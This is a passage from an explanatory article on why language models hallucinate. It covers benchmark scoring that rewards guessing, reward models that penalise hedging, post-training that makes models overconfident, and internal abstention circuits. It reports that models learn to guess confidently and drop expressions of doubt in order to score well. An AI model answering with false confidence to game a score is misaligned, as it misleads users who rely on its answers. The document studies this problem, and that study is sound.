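Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests from four influential leaderboards in June 2025 to find out how common this kind of grading is. The tests included MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which are multiple-choice exams, SWE-bench, which grades software repairs, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Nine of the ten gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model scores responses to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 5 or 6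 to a fair response with factual errors or hallucinations, and 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't meaningfully help the user. "I don't know" may well fall into the lower group, so even WildBench may reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

Using language models as graders adds to the problem, because they sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics. Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error beside its accuracy scores, but calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. A model that answered every question wrong with 0% confidence would have a calibration error of zero.

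The researchers surveyed only ten tests, which they chose for their prominence. One of the leaderboards, the Open LLM Leaderboard, stopped updating in 2025. The survey is good evidence of what developers were competing on when they built 2025 models, but weaker evidence about 2026.

### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, such as which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. For the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues reran OpenAI's published 2025 comparison of o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. They asked every question twice, once on its own and once with an added instruction to give a best guess because only right answers earn credit.

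| Model | Instructions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini would lead an accuracy leaderboard by almost five points, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. With the note added, GPT-5-mini was ahead. So o4-mini's lead came from guessing more rather than knowing more.

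The two rows for GPT-5-mini also show that it abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. When it was told to guess, the share of questions it answered rose by about 62 percentage points. Its right answers rose by 5.8 points and its wrong ones by 55.9, so only about 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without being told to guess. A score that counts only right answers gives it no credit for those abstentions.

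### Stating the penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in a test's instructions, which they call an open rubric. A developer could then add a penalty to an existing test without making the model guess how it will be graded. In February 2026, the researchers tested the effect of open rubrics on four leading models of the time: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

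One experiment tested whether a given way of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a remedy for hallucination. The remedy was a simple consistency check in which the model answers a question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. It gives the first answer if they agree and abstains if they don't. The next table shows the results on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, asked without any mention of scoring. The figures for wrong answers were calculated from the published scores and may be off by a point.

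| Model | Right, alone | Wrong, alone | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of GPT-5's wrong answers and one in seven of its right ones. Most users would probably accept that trade, but it lowers the accuracy score from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer competing on accuracy might leave the check out.

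The results change when a wrong answer loses a point (an error penalty L of 1). The table shows average scores per question with that penalty, first for models that were not told about it and then for models that were.

| Model | Not told, alone | Not told, with check | Told, alone | Told, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
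| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

When the models were told about the penalty, the check raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30 and also helped the other three models. It helped all four at least as much when they weren't told. So the check raises scores because the penalty exists, whether or not the models are told about it. Telling them has a separate benefit, because they then adjust on their own. Describing the scoring in the instructions was enough to raise GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

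Kalai and colleagues also report that, with an open rubric, the remedy helps even when errors carry no penalty. Their numbers support this, but the claim is a little misleading because they changed the remedy for this condition. Abstaining can't raise a score that counts only right answers, so they had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. GPT-5 gained one hundredth of a point from this.

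At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so a program that always abstained would have beaten them. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. The models did respond to the instructions, abstaining more as the penalty rose in all but one case, but they didn't abstain enough. All four date from 2025, and some later models might pass this test.

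### Raters who mark down doubt

Right-or-wrong grading can explain why a model answers, but not why the answer sounds sure, because "I'm not certain, but I think it's Canberra" earns the same point as "Canberra". The people who rate responses during post-training add a separate pressure to sound sure.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses and choose the better one. Developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If raters dislike signs of doubt, the reward model learns to give lower scores to responses that contain them, which trains the language model to leave them out.

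Raters seem to prefer plain statements to ones that express doubt or stress certainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined human preference data for phrases that strengthen or weaken a claim. Raters chose plain statements slightly more often than strengthened ones, by 9%, and were biased against weakened ones. A reward model showed a similar pattern, scoring plain statements 4.03 on average and strengthened ones 0.82. These preferences would produce the flat, factual tone that chatbots use for both right and wrong answers.

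Newer reward models have the same bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the one that led a major leaderboard at the time. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers. A sensible reward model should prefer right answers without this hedge and wrong answers with it. All five significantly preferred wrong answers without it. Adding the hedge to the right answer reduced their accuracy in picking it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average.

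The second result is more worrying because it means a hedge can make a right answer score below a wrong one. Training on such scores encourages a language model to drop hedges whether or not its answers are reliable. Fein and colleagues reduced the bias by removing a component that tracks hedging from the reward model's internal activity. So the bias isn't inherent to reward models, but developers have to look for it before they can correct it.

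### What post-training does to calibration

If preference training rewards confident answers, it should damage calibration, and there is good evidence that it often does. GPT-4 is the classic example. In 2023, OpenAI plotted the probability the model gave to each option in multiple-choice questions against how often that option was right. The pretrained model was well calibrated, and the version after reinforcement learning was noticeably worse. Kalai and colleagues reprint these plots.

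Multiple-choice questions are a special case because a single token is the whole answer. For open questions, "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing, so the probability of either wording alone doesn't measure the model's confidence in the answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) instead sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped them by meaning. If 35 of the 50 mean "Paris", the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. They ran more than 650 tests on four families of models, using mathematics problems, trivia and SimpleQA.

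Nearly all the pretrained models, even the small ones, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Nakkiran and colleagues explain this with an argument similar to the one about δ. If a model were 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60%, lowering its confidence there would improve its predictions, and pretraining should make that change if it is easy to learn. Reinforcement learning maximises a reward instead of predicting text, so it does not guarantee calibration. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident.

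They then compared three versions of one model, Mistral-7B. The pretrained version was fairly well calibrated, and so was the version after supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example responses. The version that had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, was significantly overconfident. This suggests that preference training caused the overconfidence, at least in that model.

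Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, followed another open model, Llama 3.1 8B, through a longer training sequence that ended with reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. They counted an answer as near-certain if the model gave its tokens an average probability of at least 95%. The last column in the table is calculated from the other two.

| After this stage | Near-certain and right | Near-certain and wrong | Wrong, as share of near-certain answers |
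|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| Example responses | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| Preference pairs | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Checkable tasks | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

The share of near-certain answers that were wrong roughly tripled, as the last column shows. Huang and colleagues stress that near-certain errors rose more than thirteenfold, but that overstates the damage because near-certain right answers also almost quadrupled. Other tables in the paper are inconsistent with one another, including on whether post-training raised or lowered the same models' accuracy, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size.

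The two studies differ on supervised fine-tuning, which did little harm in one and doubled the share of near-certain errors in the other. They used different measures of confidence and different example responses. *BaseCal* (2026) cites evidence that both instruction tuning and RLHF can cause overconfidence, so supervised fine-tuning can't be ruled out as a cause. The evidence that preference training causes overconfidence is more consistent.

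Post-trained models can also be underconfident. When Nakkiran and colleagues had them reason step by step, they were underconfident on school mathematics and overconfident on competition problems. Since many current models reason before they answer, calibration results for direct answers may not apply to them. All these measurements use probabilities or repeated samples, and the confidence a model states in words can behave differently. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier work in which post-trained models' stated confidence was better calibrated than confidence measured in these ways.

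### How much the incentives explain

Users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge is a weakness of the open-rubric proposal. Wu, the sesame farmer, did not tell his app that he would lose his crop if it recommended the wrong herbicide, so even a model that abstains well when told the stakes might have answered him. An open-rubric test measures whether a model can follow stated stakes, but Wu needed a model that could infer them from his question. The argument for stating the penalty anyway is that graders must use some penalty, and a model that isn't told what it is can lose points merely for assuming a different one. Kalai and colleagues suggest that tests with unstated penalties, matched to the harm an error would do, could measure whether models can infer the stakes, though agreeing on the harms would be hard.

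Instructions may also work poorly on weaker models. Huang and colleagues told an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer "I do not know" unless it was completely confident. This removed less than 6% of the wrong answers it was nearly certain of, but about a third of the right ones.

A second objection is that some tests already penalise errors. AA-Omniscience does, and Kalai and colleagues cite a similar net score in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. They reply that a few such tests can't outweigh the many that reward accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* takes a similar view.

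 The 2026 paper argues that training improves whatever developers measure, and that they generally don't measure calibration.

Recent releases fit this reply only partly. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra abstained far more than its predecessor, while Claude Fable 5.1 guessed more than Fable 5. OpenAI and Anthropic compete on much the same public tests, so the tests can't explain why their models changed in opposite directions. The developers' own choices must matter a good deal. GPT-5-mini is further evidence of this, since OpenAI released it even though its abstentions lowered its accuracy on SimpleQA.

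The argument also explains why hallucinations persist better than it explains where they come from. In its summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI acknowledges that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". A leaderboard affects a model only through the people who choose its training data and methods and decide which version to release. The SimpleQA experiment shows that accuracy scores would make a useful remedy look bad. It doesn't show that any developer rejected a remedy for that reason, or that models would abstain more if the leaderboards changed.

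Right-or-wrong grading can also encourage guessing more directly, because reinforcement learning often uses it as the reward. A model that abstains then gets the same reward as one that is wrong, so the proof that guessing never scores worse than abstaining applies during training, even without a leaderboard. Near-certain errors rose after the last stage of the Llama sequence, which is consistent with this, though the evidence comes from one model and the change was small. If the training reward is the main way grading encourages guessing, a developer can reduce guessing by changing the reward, even if public tests stay the same.

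## What happens inside a model that answers without knowing

Post-training can teach a model to abstain, but the same model may still abstain on one question and invent an answer to the next. The model may be failing to act on an internal signal that distinguishes the second question from one it can answer, or it may have no such signal. Developers could make better use of the signal if it exists. Otherwise, the warning has to come from a search or a person who checks the answer.

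### Familiar names

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic looked for such a signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They broke its internal activity down into features, patterns that each correspond to a recognisable concept, such as basketball or an unfamiliar name. They traced which features strengthened or suppressed others, then tested these links by turning features up or down.

Haiku completed the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", but when a user asked the same thing in a chat, it apologised and said it could find no such sports figure. In the chat, features that respond to almost any chat prompt had switched on a group of "can't answer" features. This model therefore declines to answer by default in chats, and something has to switch those features off before it will answer.

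A question about Michael Jordan activates features for known names and known answers. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers turned up the known-name and known-answer features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they turned the same features down for Jordan, it sometimes gave words such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport.

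The mechanism fails when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. It abstained when asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher at Anthropic. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the known-name features, and when the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model abstained for Karpathy too. When the default to abstain is off, the model gives a plausible answer, such as a famous deep-learning paper for a deep-learning researcher.

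These are case studies of a few prompts, and the researchers had to push features far beyond their usual strength to get clear effects. Turning up the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline to answer about Jordan, so the features they found are only part of the mechanism.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had already found something similar on a larger scale in open models (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024). They asked Google's Gemma 2 for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. One feature responded to known names of all four kinds, such as the song "Yellow Submarine", and another responded to unknown ones, such as the made-up "Turquoise Submarine".

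On 100 questions about unknown names, turning up the unknown-name feature made the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, abstain almost every time. The increase was about twice the size of the model's normal activity at that point, so this shows that the feature can cause abstention, but not that it usually does. When the researchers instead edited the model so that it could no longer produce this signal, it abstained much less often, which is better evidence of the feature's ordinary role. Effects in larger models were similar but weaker.

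The researchers had found these features in the version of Gemma that had only been pretrained, yet the same features controlled abstention in the chat version. Pretraining apparently teaches a model to distinguish names it knows from names it doesn't, and post-training connects that distinction to abstention. The distinction is less closely connected to what the model says about its own knowledge. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the model whether it was sure it knew an unknown name, it still leaned towards "yes".

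A signal about a name is also a poor guide to whether the model knows a particular fact about it. A name could count as known in this experiment even if the model got several facts about it wrong, as Haiku did with Karpathy. The researchers found a feature that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones, but its AUROC was only 0.73.

The signal may not be specific to missing knowledge either. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared three reasons for declining in the open model Qwen3-4B: an ambiguous question, an unknown subject and a harmful request. For each reason, they wrote pairs of questions that differed only in the relevant detail, such as a real novel or an invented one, and measured the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two. Adding the difference for one reason into the model changed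 how often it declined for the other two, and made it decline more questions it should have answered. In this model, abstention and safety refusal partly share a mechanism. Training a model to make fewer needless refusals might therefore also make it guess more, though Itai and colleagues did not test this.

### The margin between answering and abstaining

Many questions that a model should decline contain no unfamiliar name. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied three kinds of such questions in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, using ten open models from five developers, with 3 to 14 billion parameters each. They took 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, half for training and half for testing.

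- KUQ includes questions that nobody can answer, about unsolved problems or future events.
- SQuAD 2.0 gives the model a passage and includes plausible questions that the passage doesn't answer.
- MuSiQue requires facts from several documents, and for the unanswerable questions one of those documents is missing.

Just before a model writes its first token, it has a score for every token in its vocabulary. The researchers listed 17 tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Unclear" and "Cannot", and counted every other token as the start of an answer. They then defined the commit-abstain margin:

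Δ = highest score of any answering token − highest score of any abstaining token.

If Δ is positive, the model leans towards answering. The sign of Δ matched what the model then wrote in 97.6% of cases. Most of the exceptions were responses that began as an answer and then changed course.

The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811, meaning that in random pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one had the larger margin about 81% of the time. Even so, 27% of unanswerable questions had a positive margin. The rate ranged from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

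The paper's subtitle mentions only models that "hallucinate instead of abstaining", but its full results include just as many errors of the opposite kind. On average, the models leaned towards abstaining (a negative margin) on about 29% of answerable questions. An explanation of why abstention signals are too weak therefore covers only half of all the errors.

### Finding the components that matter

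A model processes text in a sequence of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from other parts of the text, and an MLP, a small network that transforms the information at one position. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running total, and the model computes the token scores from the final total. The margin can therefore be split into a sum:

Δ = κ + v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K

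Here v₁ to v_K are the contributions of the K heads and MLPs, and κ is the contribution from everything else. A positive contribution pushes the model towards answering and a negative one towards abstaining. The split treats one rescaling step at the end of the model as fixed, a standard approximation.

For example, Llama 3.2 3B answered yes to a KUQ question about whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. The margin was +7.94, and the MLP in layer 19 alone contributed +8.27. The MLPs in layers 21 and 27 contributed −2.29 and −2.73, which wasn't enough to reverse the margin.

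A component that adds the same amount to every question doesn't help separate the questions, even if that amount is large. Nguyen and colleagues therefore gave each candidate component a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that scales its output, and adjusted the gates in three steps while leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

1. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
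2. From that starting point, they trained them again with added pressure to open every gate. A component whose gate stayed closed was labelled abstention-promoting.
3. From the same starting point, they trained them with pressure to close every gate. A component whose gate stayed open was labelled commitment-promoting.

Components that followed the pressure both times were irrelevant. Of the rest, those that kept the same role in at least eight of ten runs formed what the researchers call the Commit-Abstain Circuit. The circuit contained a median of 5.2% of a model's components, and its contributions alone gave the margin the right sign in 88% of cases.

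Components that promote answering tended to come earlier than those that promote abstaining. The running margin in favor of answering rose through the first 80% of the layers, both for questions the model answered wrongly and for those it rightly declined. It then fell sharply for the declined questions. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models build up a commitment to answer, which later abstention signals often fail to overturn.

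Late correction explains some models better than others. In Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, the components that promote abstention came later than those that promote answering, by an average of 13% to 14% of the model's depth. In Gemma 3 4B the gap was only 2%, yet that model leaned towards answering unanswerable questions more often than any other, so late correction is unlikely to be its main problem.

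The two labels can also be misleading. Removing the commitment-promoting components flipped 31.7% of all test questions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. One likely reason is that the labels depend on which type of question a component's contribution to the margin is higher for, not on whether that contribution is positive or negative. For example, a component that lowers the margin only on unanswerable questions helps the model abstain when it should, but the method labels it commitment-promoting because its contribution is higher on answerable ones.

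The token list may be another reason. Every token outside the 17 counts as an answer, so a model damaged enough to write nonsense counts as answering. This also affects an experiment in which the researchers amplified components up to a thousandfold. Amplifying the commitment-promoting components removed almost all needless abstentions, while amplifying the abstention-promoting ones left most models with about as many unsupported answers as before. The researchers take this as evidence that abstention signals are inherently weaker. At up to threefold amplification, which disturbs the model less, the two had similar effects, with needless abstentions falling from 32% to 21% and unsupported answers from 30% to 20%.

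### A policy that reads the circuit

If adding the contributions into a single margin loses information, a program that uses them separately should make better decisions. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small neural network to do this for each model. On test questions, it chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin. A similar network given randomly chosen components outside the circuit averaged 69.4%. So the circuit contains information that most other components lack, regardless of what the labels mean.

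The improvement came mostly from fewer needless abstentions. The next table shows the results for each dataset, with error rates calculated from the published accuracy and recall and averaged over the ten models.

| Dataset | Unanswerable questions answered: margin | Unanswerable questions answered: policy | Answerable questions declined: margin | Answerable questions declined: policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
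| KUQ | 35% | 8% | 24% | 7% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 42% | 39% | 25% | 12% |
| MuSiQue | 12% | 26% | 47% | 19% |
| All three | 30% | 25% | 32% | 13% |

On MuSiQue, the policy more than doubled the rate of unsupported answers. With equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, it gained about two answers for each extra error. Even if all the gained answers were right, the policy would be worth using only at an error penalty below 2. It computes a probability that the question is answerable, so a more cautious user could raise the threshold for answering, but this would cause more needless abstentions.

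The policy greatly reduced unsupported answers only on KUQ. Its questions about unsolved problems and future events may be recognisable from their wording, so the network could have learned to spot those types of question without detecting what the model knows. The policy barely reduced unsupported answers on SQuAD, where the unanswerable questions resemble the answerable ones. It improved decisions by an average of 6.9 points on two datasets it had not been trained on, but one of them, SelfAware, also contains questions with no definitive answer. Matched pairs like those of Itai and colleagues would be a better test.

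### Failure of control or failure of knowledge

Nguyen and colleagues describe hallucination as a failure of control rather than knowledge, because the model's activity contains signs that a question is unanswerable and the model answers anyway. The AUROC of 0.811 can't establish this by itself, because it is an average over all questions, and on the 27% that went wrong the margin favoured answering. The margin is also nearly the same as the decision, so it can't reveal a gap between an internal signal and behaviour.

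The policy is better evidence because it used the same model's activity and made fewer mistakes in total, counting both kinds. Some of the models' errors were therefore avoidable using information already present in their activity. But the policy reduced unsupported answers only from 30% to 25%, and it had been trained on labelled examples of the same kinds of question.

The paper's two case studies are also doubtful examples of hallucination. The answer about multiple sclerosis, that data sharing and patient engagement can improve monitoring, is a reasonable opinion. The other case used a passage about a Scottish election, which said that many of Labour's key figures had lost their seats. The question asked whose key figures had returned to parliament, and Ministral 3B corrected the false premise by answering that Labour's had not. Both responses count as errors because the dataset labels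 the questions unanswerable.

More importantly, the study leaves out wrong answers to questions that have an answer, such as those about Kalai's birthday and Karpathy's papers, and all those in AA-Omniscience. It also did not test any model near the size of the leading commercial ones.

There is some evidence of a different failure of control on questions that have answers, in which the model represents the right answer internally but gives a wrong one. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) tested 13 open models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, on short factual questions. They measured how strongly the activity in the middle layers favoured the first token of the right answer. They counted the answer as readable if this token was favoured over the first tokens of up to eight answers to other questions of the same kind, such as other people's birthplaces. The right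 answer was readable in a substantial fraction of the failures.

The researchers then raised the final support for that token to the level typical of the model's successful answers. In most of the models, this made the token the top choice in most failures, but most of the full answers were still wrong. Beating eight alternatives is also a much lower standard than knowing the answer, because a model has to choose from its whole vocabulary when it answers. The result is evidence of partial knowledge that a better process might use, but it doesn't mean the model had the answer all along.

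You can reveal the same kind of failure without looking inside the model by rewording a question. *HACK* (2025) first checks that a model consistently answers a direct question correctly, then looks for prompts with the same meaning that make it hallucinate. Wu's app may have failed this way, since it named fomesafen as the cause only after the sesame had died. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can make such errors with high certainty, so a wrong answer may show no sign of doubt even when the model has the right knowledge.

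False beliefs are the hardest case for the control explanation. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, use the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The model has a strong and well-founded association between Obama and Chicago, and it retrieves Chicago much as it would retrieve a correct fact. (The paper's example of a correct answer, that Obama studied in Chicago, is itself wrong. He studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.)

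To separate these errors from plain guesses, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. An error counted as associated with the subject if blocking changed the predictions more than it did on average for correct answers. Other errors, such as giving a random city for an unknown person, counted as unassociated. In Llama 3 8B, a classifier trained on the model's final internal state distinguished unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but its AUROC for associated errors was only 0.69. Using the probability of the answer token to detect associated errors worked no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.49. Training the model to abstain was also less effective for associated errors, succeeding on 33% of them compared with 82% of unassociated ones.

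Some of this similarity is inevitable because the sorting method selects errors that depend on the subject as heavily as correct answers do. But Cheang and colleagues found the same similarity when they disturbed other parts of the model, which makes the result more convincing. An AUROC of 0.69 means some signal remains, though too little to rely on.

Only 16% of all errors were associated, but the share was higher for more popular subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views. Almost every error about the least popular subjects was an unassociated guess, while associated errors made up about 29% of errors about the most popular. Well-known subjects probably come up more often in people's questions to chatbots than in this test, so associated errors, which have the weakest internal warning, may also be more common in everyday use.

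## Estimating whether an answer is likely to be wrong

A user can't tell from a model's average error rate whether a particular answer is safe to act on. Researchers have found several ways to measure the uncertainty of a single answer from an existing model. The methods differ in what they need and how much work they add. In the table, "graded answers" are past answers that someone has marked right or wrong.

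| Method | What it needs | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The probability of each token | None |
| Stated confidence | Only the model's text | A few more words, or a second question |
| Agreement between samples | Several answers to the same question | One to ten more answers |
| Semantic entropy | Several answers and a model that compares meanings | About ten more answers, plus the comparisons |
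| Probe | The model's internal activity and graded answers | Almost none |
| Add-on estimator | The model's text and graded answers | One pass through a small model |

### Token probabilities

The estimate that needs the least computation is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, but it gives long answers low scores just for being long. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of three tokens scores 0.73 and one of twenty tokens scores 0.12. The usual fix is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, which is 0.9 for both answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) note in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that this has had some success in practice but has little theory behind it. The geometric mean also doesn't solve the problem that one answer can be worded in several ways.

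Kadavath and colleagues showed in 2022 that models can be well calibrated on multiple-choice questions if the prompt has a suitable format, according to *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024). Kadavath and colleagues also introduced P(True), which avoids the problem of wording. The model gets a question with a proposed answer and judges whether the answer is true or false. The score is the probability of the token "True".

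P(True) is still a common baseline, but not a strong one. Terven and colleagues used it on answers by the open model Qwen3-14B and got an AUROC of 0.78 on trivia questions and 0.65 on NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into Google. The companies behind many commercial models also hide the token probabilities, so outsiders can't compute either score.

### Confidence in words or percentages

Anyone can ask a model how sure it is. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) describes a typical version, in which the model sees the question and its own answer again and rates its confidence from 0 to 100. But this rating is also text generated by the model, so it may reflect a style learned in training and have little to do with how reliable the answer is.

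How a model is asked for its confidence makes a difference. Wang and Zhang (2026) compared 24 methods that estimate uncertainty from a model's text alone in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*. The table shows their results for stated confidence, averaged over three sets of questions and four models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. For the columns headed "five answers", they asked each question five times and averaged the confidence of answers with the same meaning.

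| How the model states its confidence | AUROC, one answer | AUROC, five answers | ECE, one answer | ECE, five answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons, then gives a number | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Gives two candidate answers, each with a number | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Spreads 100% over several candidates and "none of the above" | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Uses phrases such as "I am not very sure", which a table converts to numbers | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

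Making the model consider alternatives helps, probably because it then has to compare them. But results differ widely between models. On questions that require combining several facts, the small Qwen3-4B had an ECE of 0.64 when it reasoned and then gave its confidence as a number, compared with 0.12 for GPT-5-mini. Asking repeatedly can also make calibration worse. On one set of easier questions, GPT-5-mini was right about 95% of the time and almost perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.01. With five answers, its ECE rose to 0.11. Wang and Zhang suggest that a few stray answers lowered the model's confidence, which had been about right.

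Stated confidence does much worse on hard questions. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 1,953 responses that models including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 gave to difficult benchmarks. The AUROC was 0.61 and the ECE was 0.30. Recalibration lowered the ECE to 0.03 but did not change the AUROC.

Where token probabilities are visible, they can make stated confidence finer. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has the model give its confidence as a digit d from 0 to 9, and averages over all ten digits:

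c = Σ P(d) × (d/10 + 0.05).

If a model gives the digit 9 a probability of 60% and the digit 5 a probability of 40%, its confidence is then 0.79. Using only the most likely digit would give 0.95.

### Agreement between repeated samples

Models pick tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. The agreement score is the share of K sampled answers that match the most common one. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday would have scored one third, the lowest possible score for three samples. The consistency check Kalai and colleagues tried on GPT-5 was this method with two samples.

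A reasoning model needs a lot of computation for each extra sample because it has to work through the whole problem again. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) measured how much the extra samples help, using three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. The table gives the average AUROC for stated confidence, for agreement, and for the plain average of the two.

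| Subject | Confidence, 1 sample | Confidence, 8 samples | Agreement, 8 samples | Both, 2 samples | Both, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Other sciences | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

Combining agreement and stated confidence across two samples predicted errors better than using either signal alone across eight. This is probably because agreement between two samples can only be 50% or 100%, which leaves many ties for stated confidence to break. Performance also depends on the subject. In law, the AUROC was only 0.68 even with eight samples and both signals. Most of the tasks were multiple-choice, where a program can easily tell whether two answers agree.

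### Semantic entropy

In free text, two answers can agree without sharing a word. Farquhar and colleagues deal with this by sorting the samples into groups by meaning. They sample ten answers, and a language model judges whether each answer, read together with the question, implies another and the other way round. If both hold, the two go into the same group. The semantic entropy of a question x is then

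SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) × ln P(c | x),

where the sum runs over the groups c, and P(c | x) is the probability that an answer falls into group c. The original version computes P(c | x) from token probabilities. For models that hide these, the discrete version uses the share of samples in each group, and it performs about as well.

Take a question about which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets. Suppose that six of ten answers name KRAS G12C in various wordings, three name KRAS G12D and one names something else. The groups have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so

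SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90.

Entropy ranges from 0, when all ten answers mean the same thing, to ln 10 ≈ 2.30, when no two do. Groups of six and four would give 0.67. The agreement score would be 60%, the same as in the previous example, but entropy also reflects how widely the other four answers scatter.

A semantic entropy of 0.90 applies to the question, not to any one answer, so a user who sees the one answer that differs from the rest gets the same score as a user who sees the correct answer, KRAS G12C. For this reason, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues object to using entropy to decide whether to show a given answer. They instead count how many other samples match that answer.

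Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.69 for entropy over exact wordings and 0.70 for P(True). The models were Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, all long out of date. The method may not work at all on hard reasoning benchmarks. When Hayes and colleagues sampled answers directly from Llama 3.1 8B, they found semantic entropy and similar scores close to chance, and more samples didn't help.

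The method can also group answers incorrectly. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. Both are right, but the method put them in separate groups and flagged the answer as unreliable.

### Ten identical wrong answers

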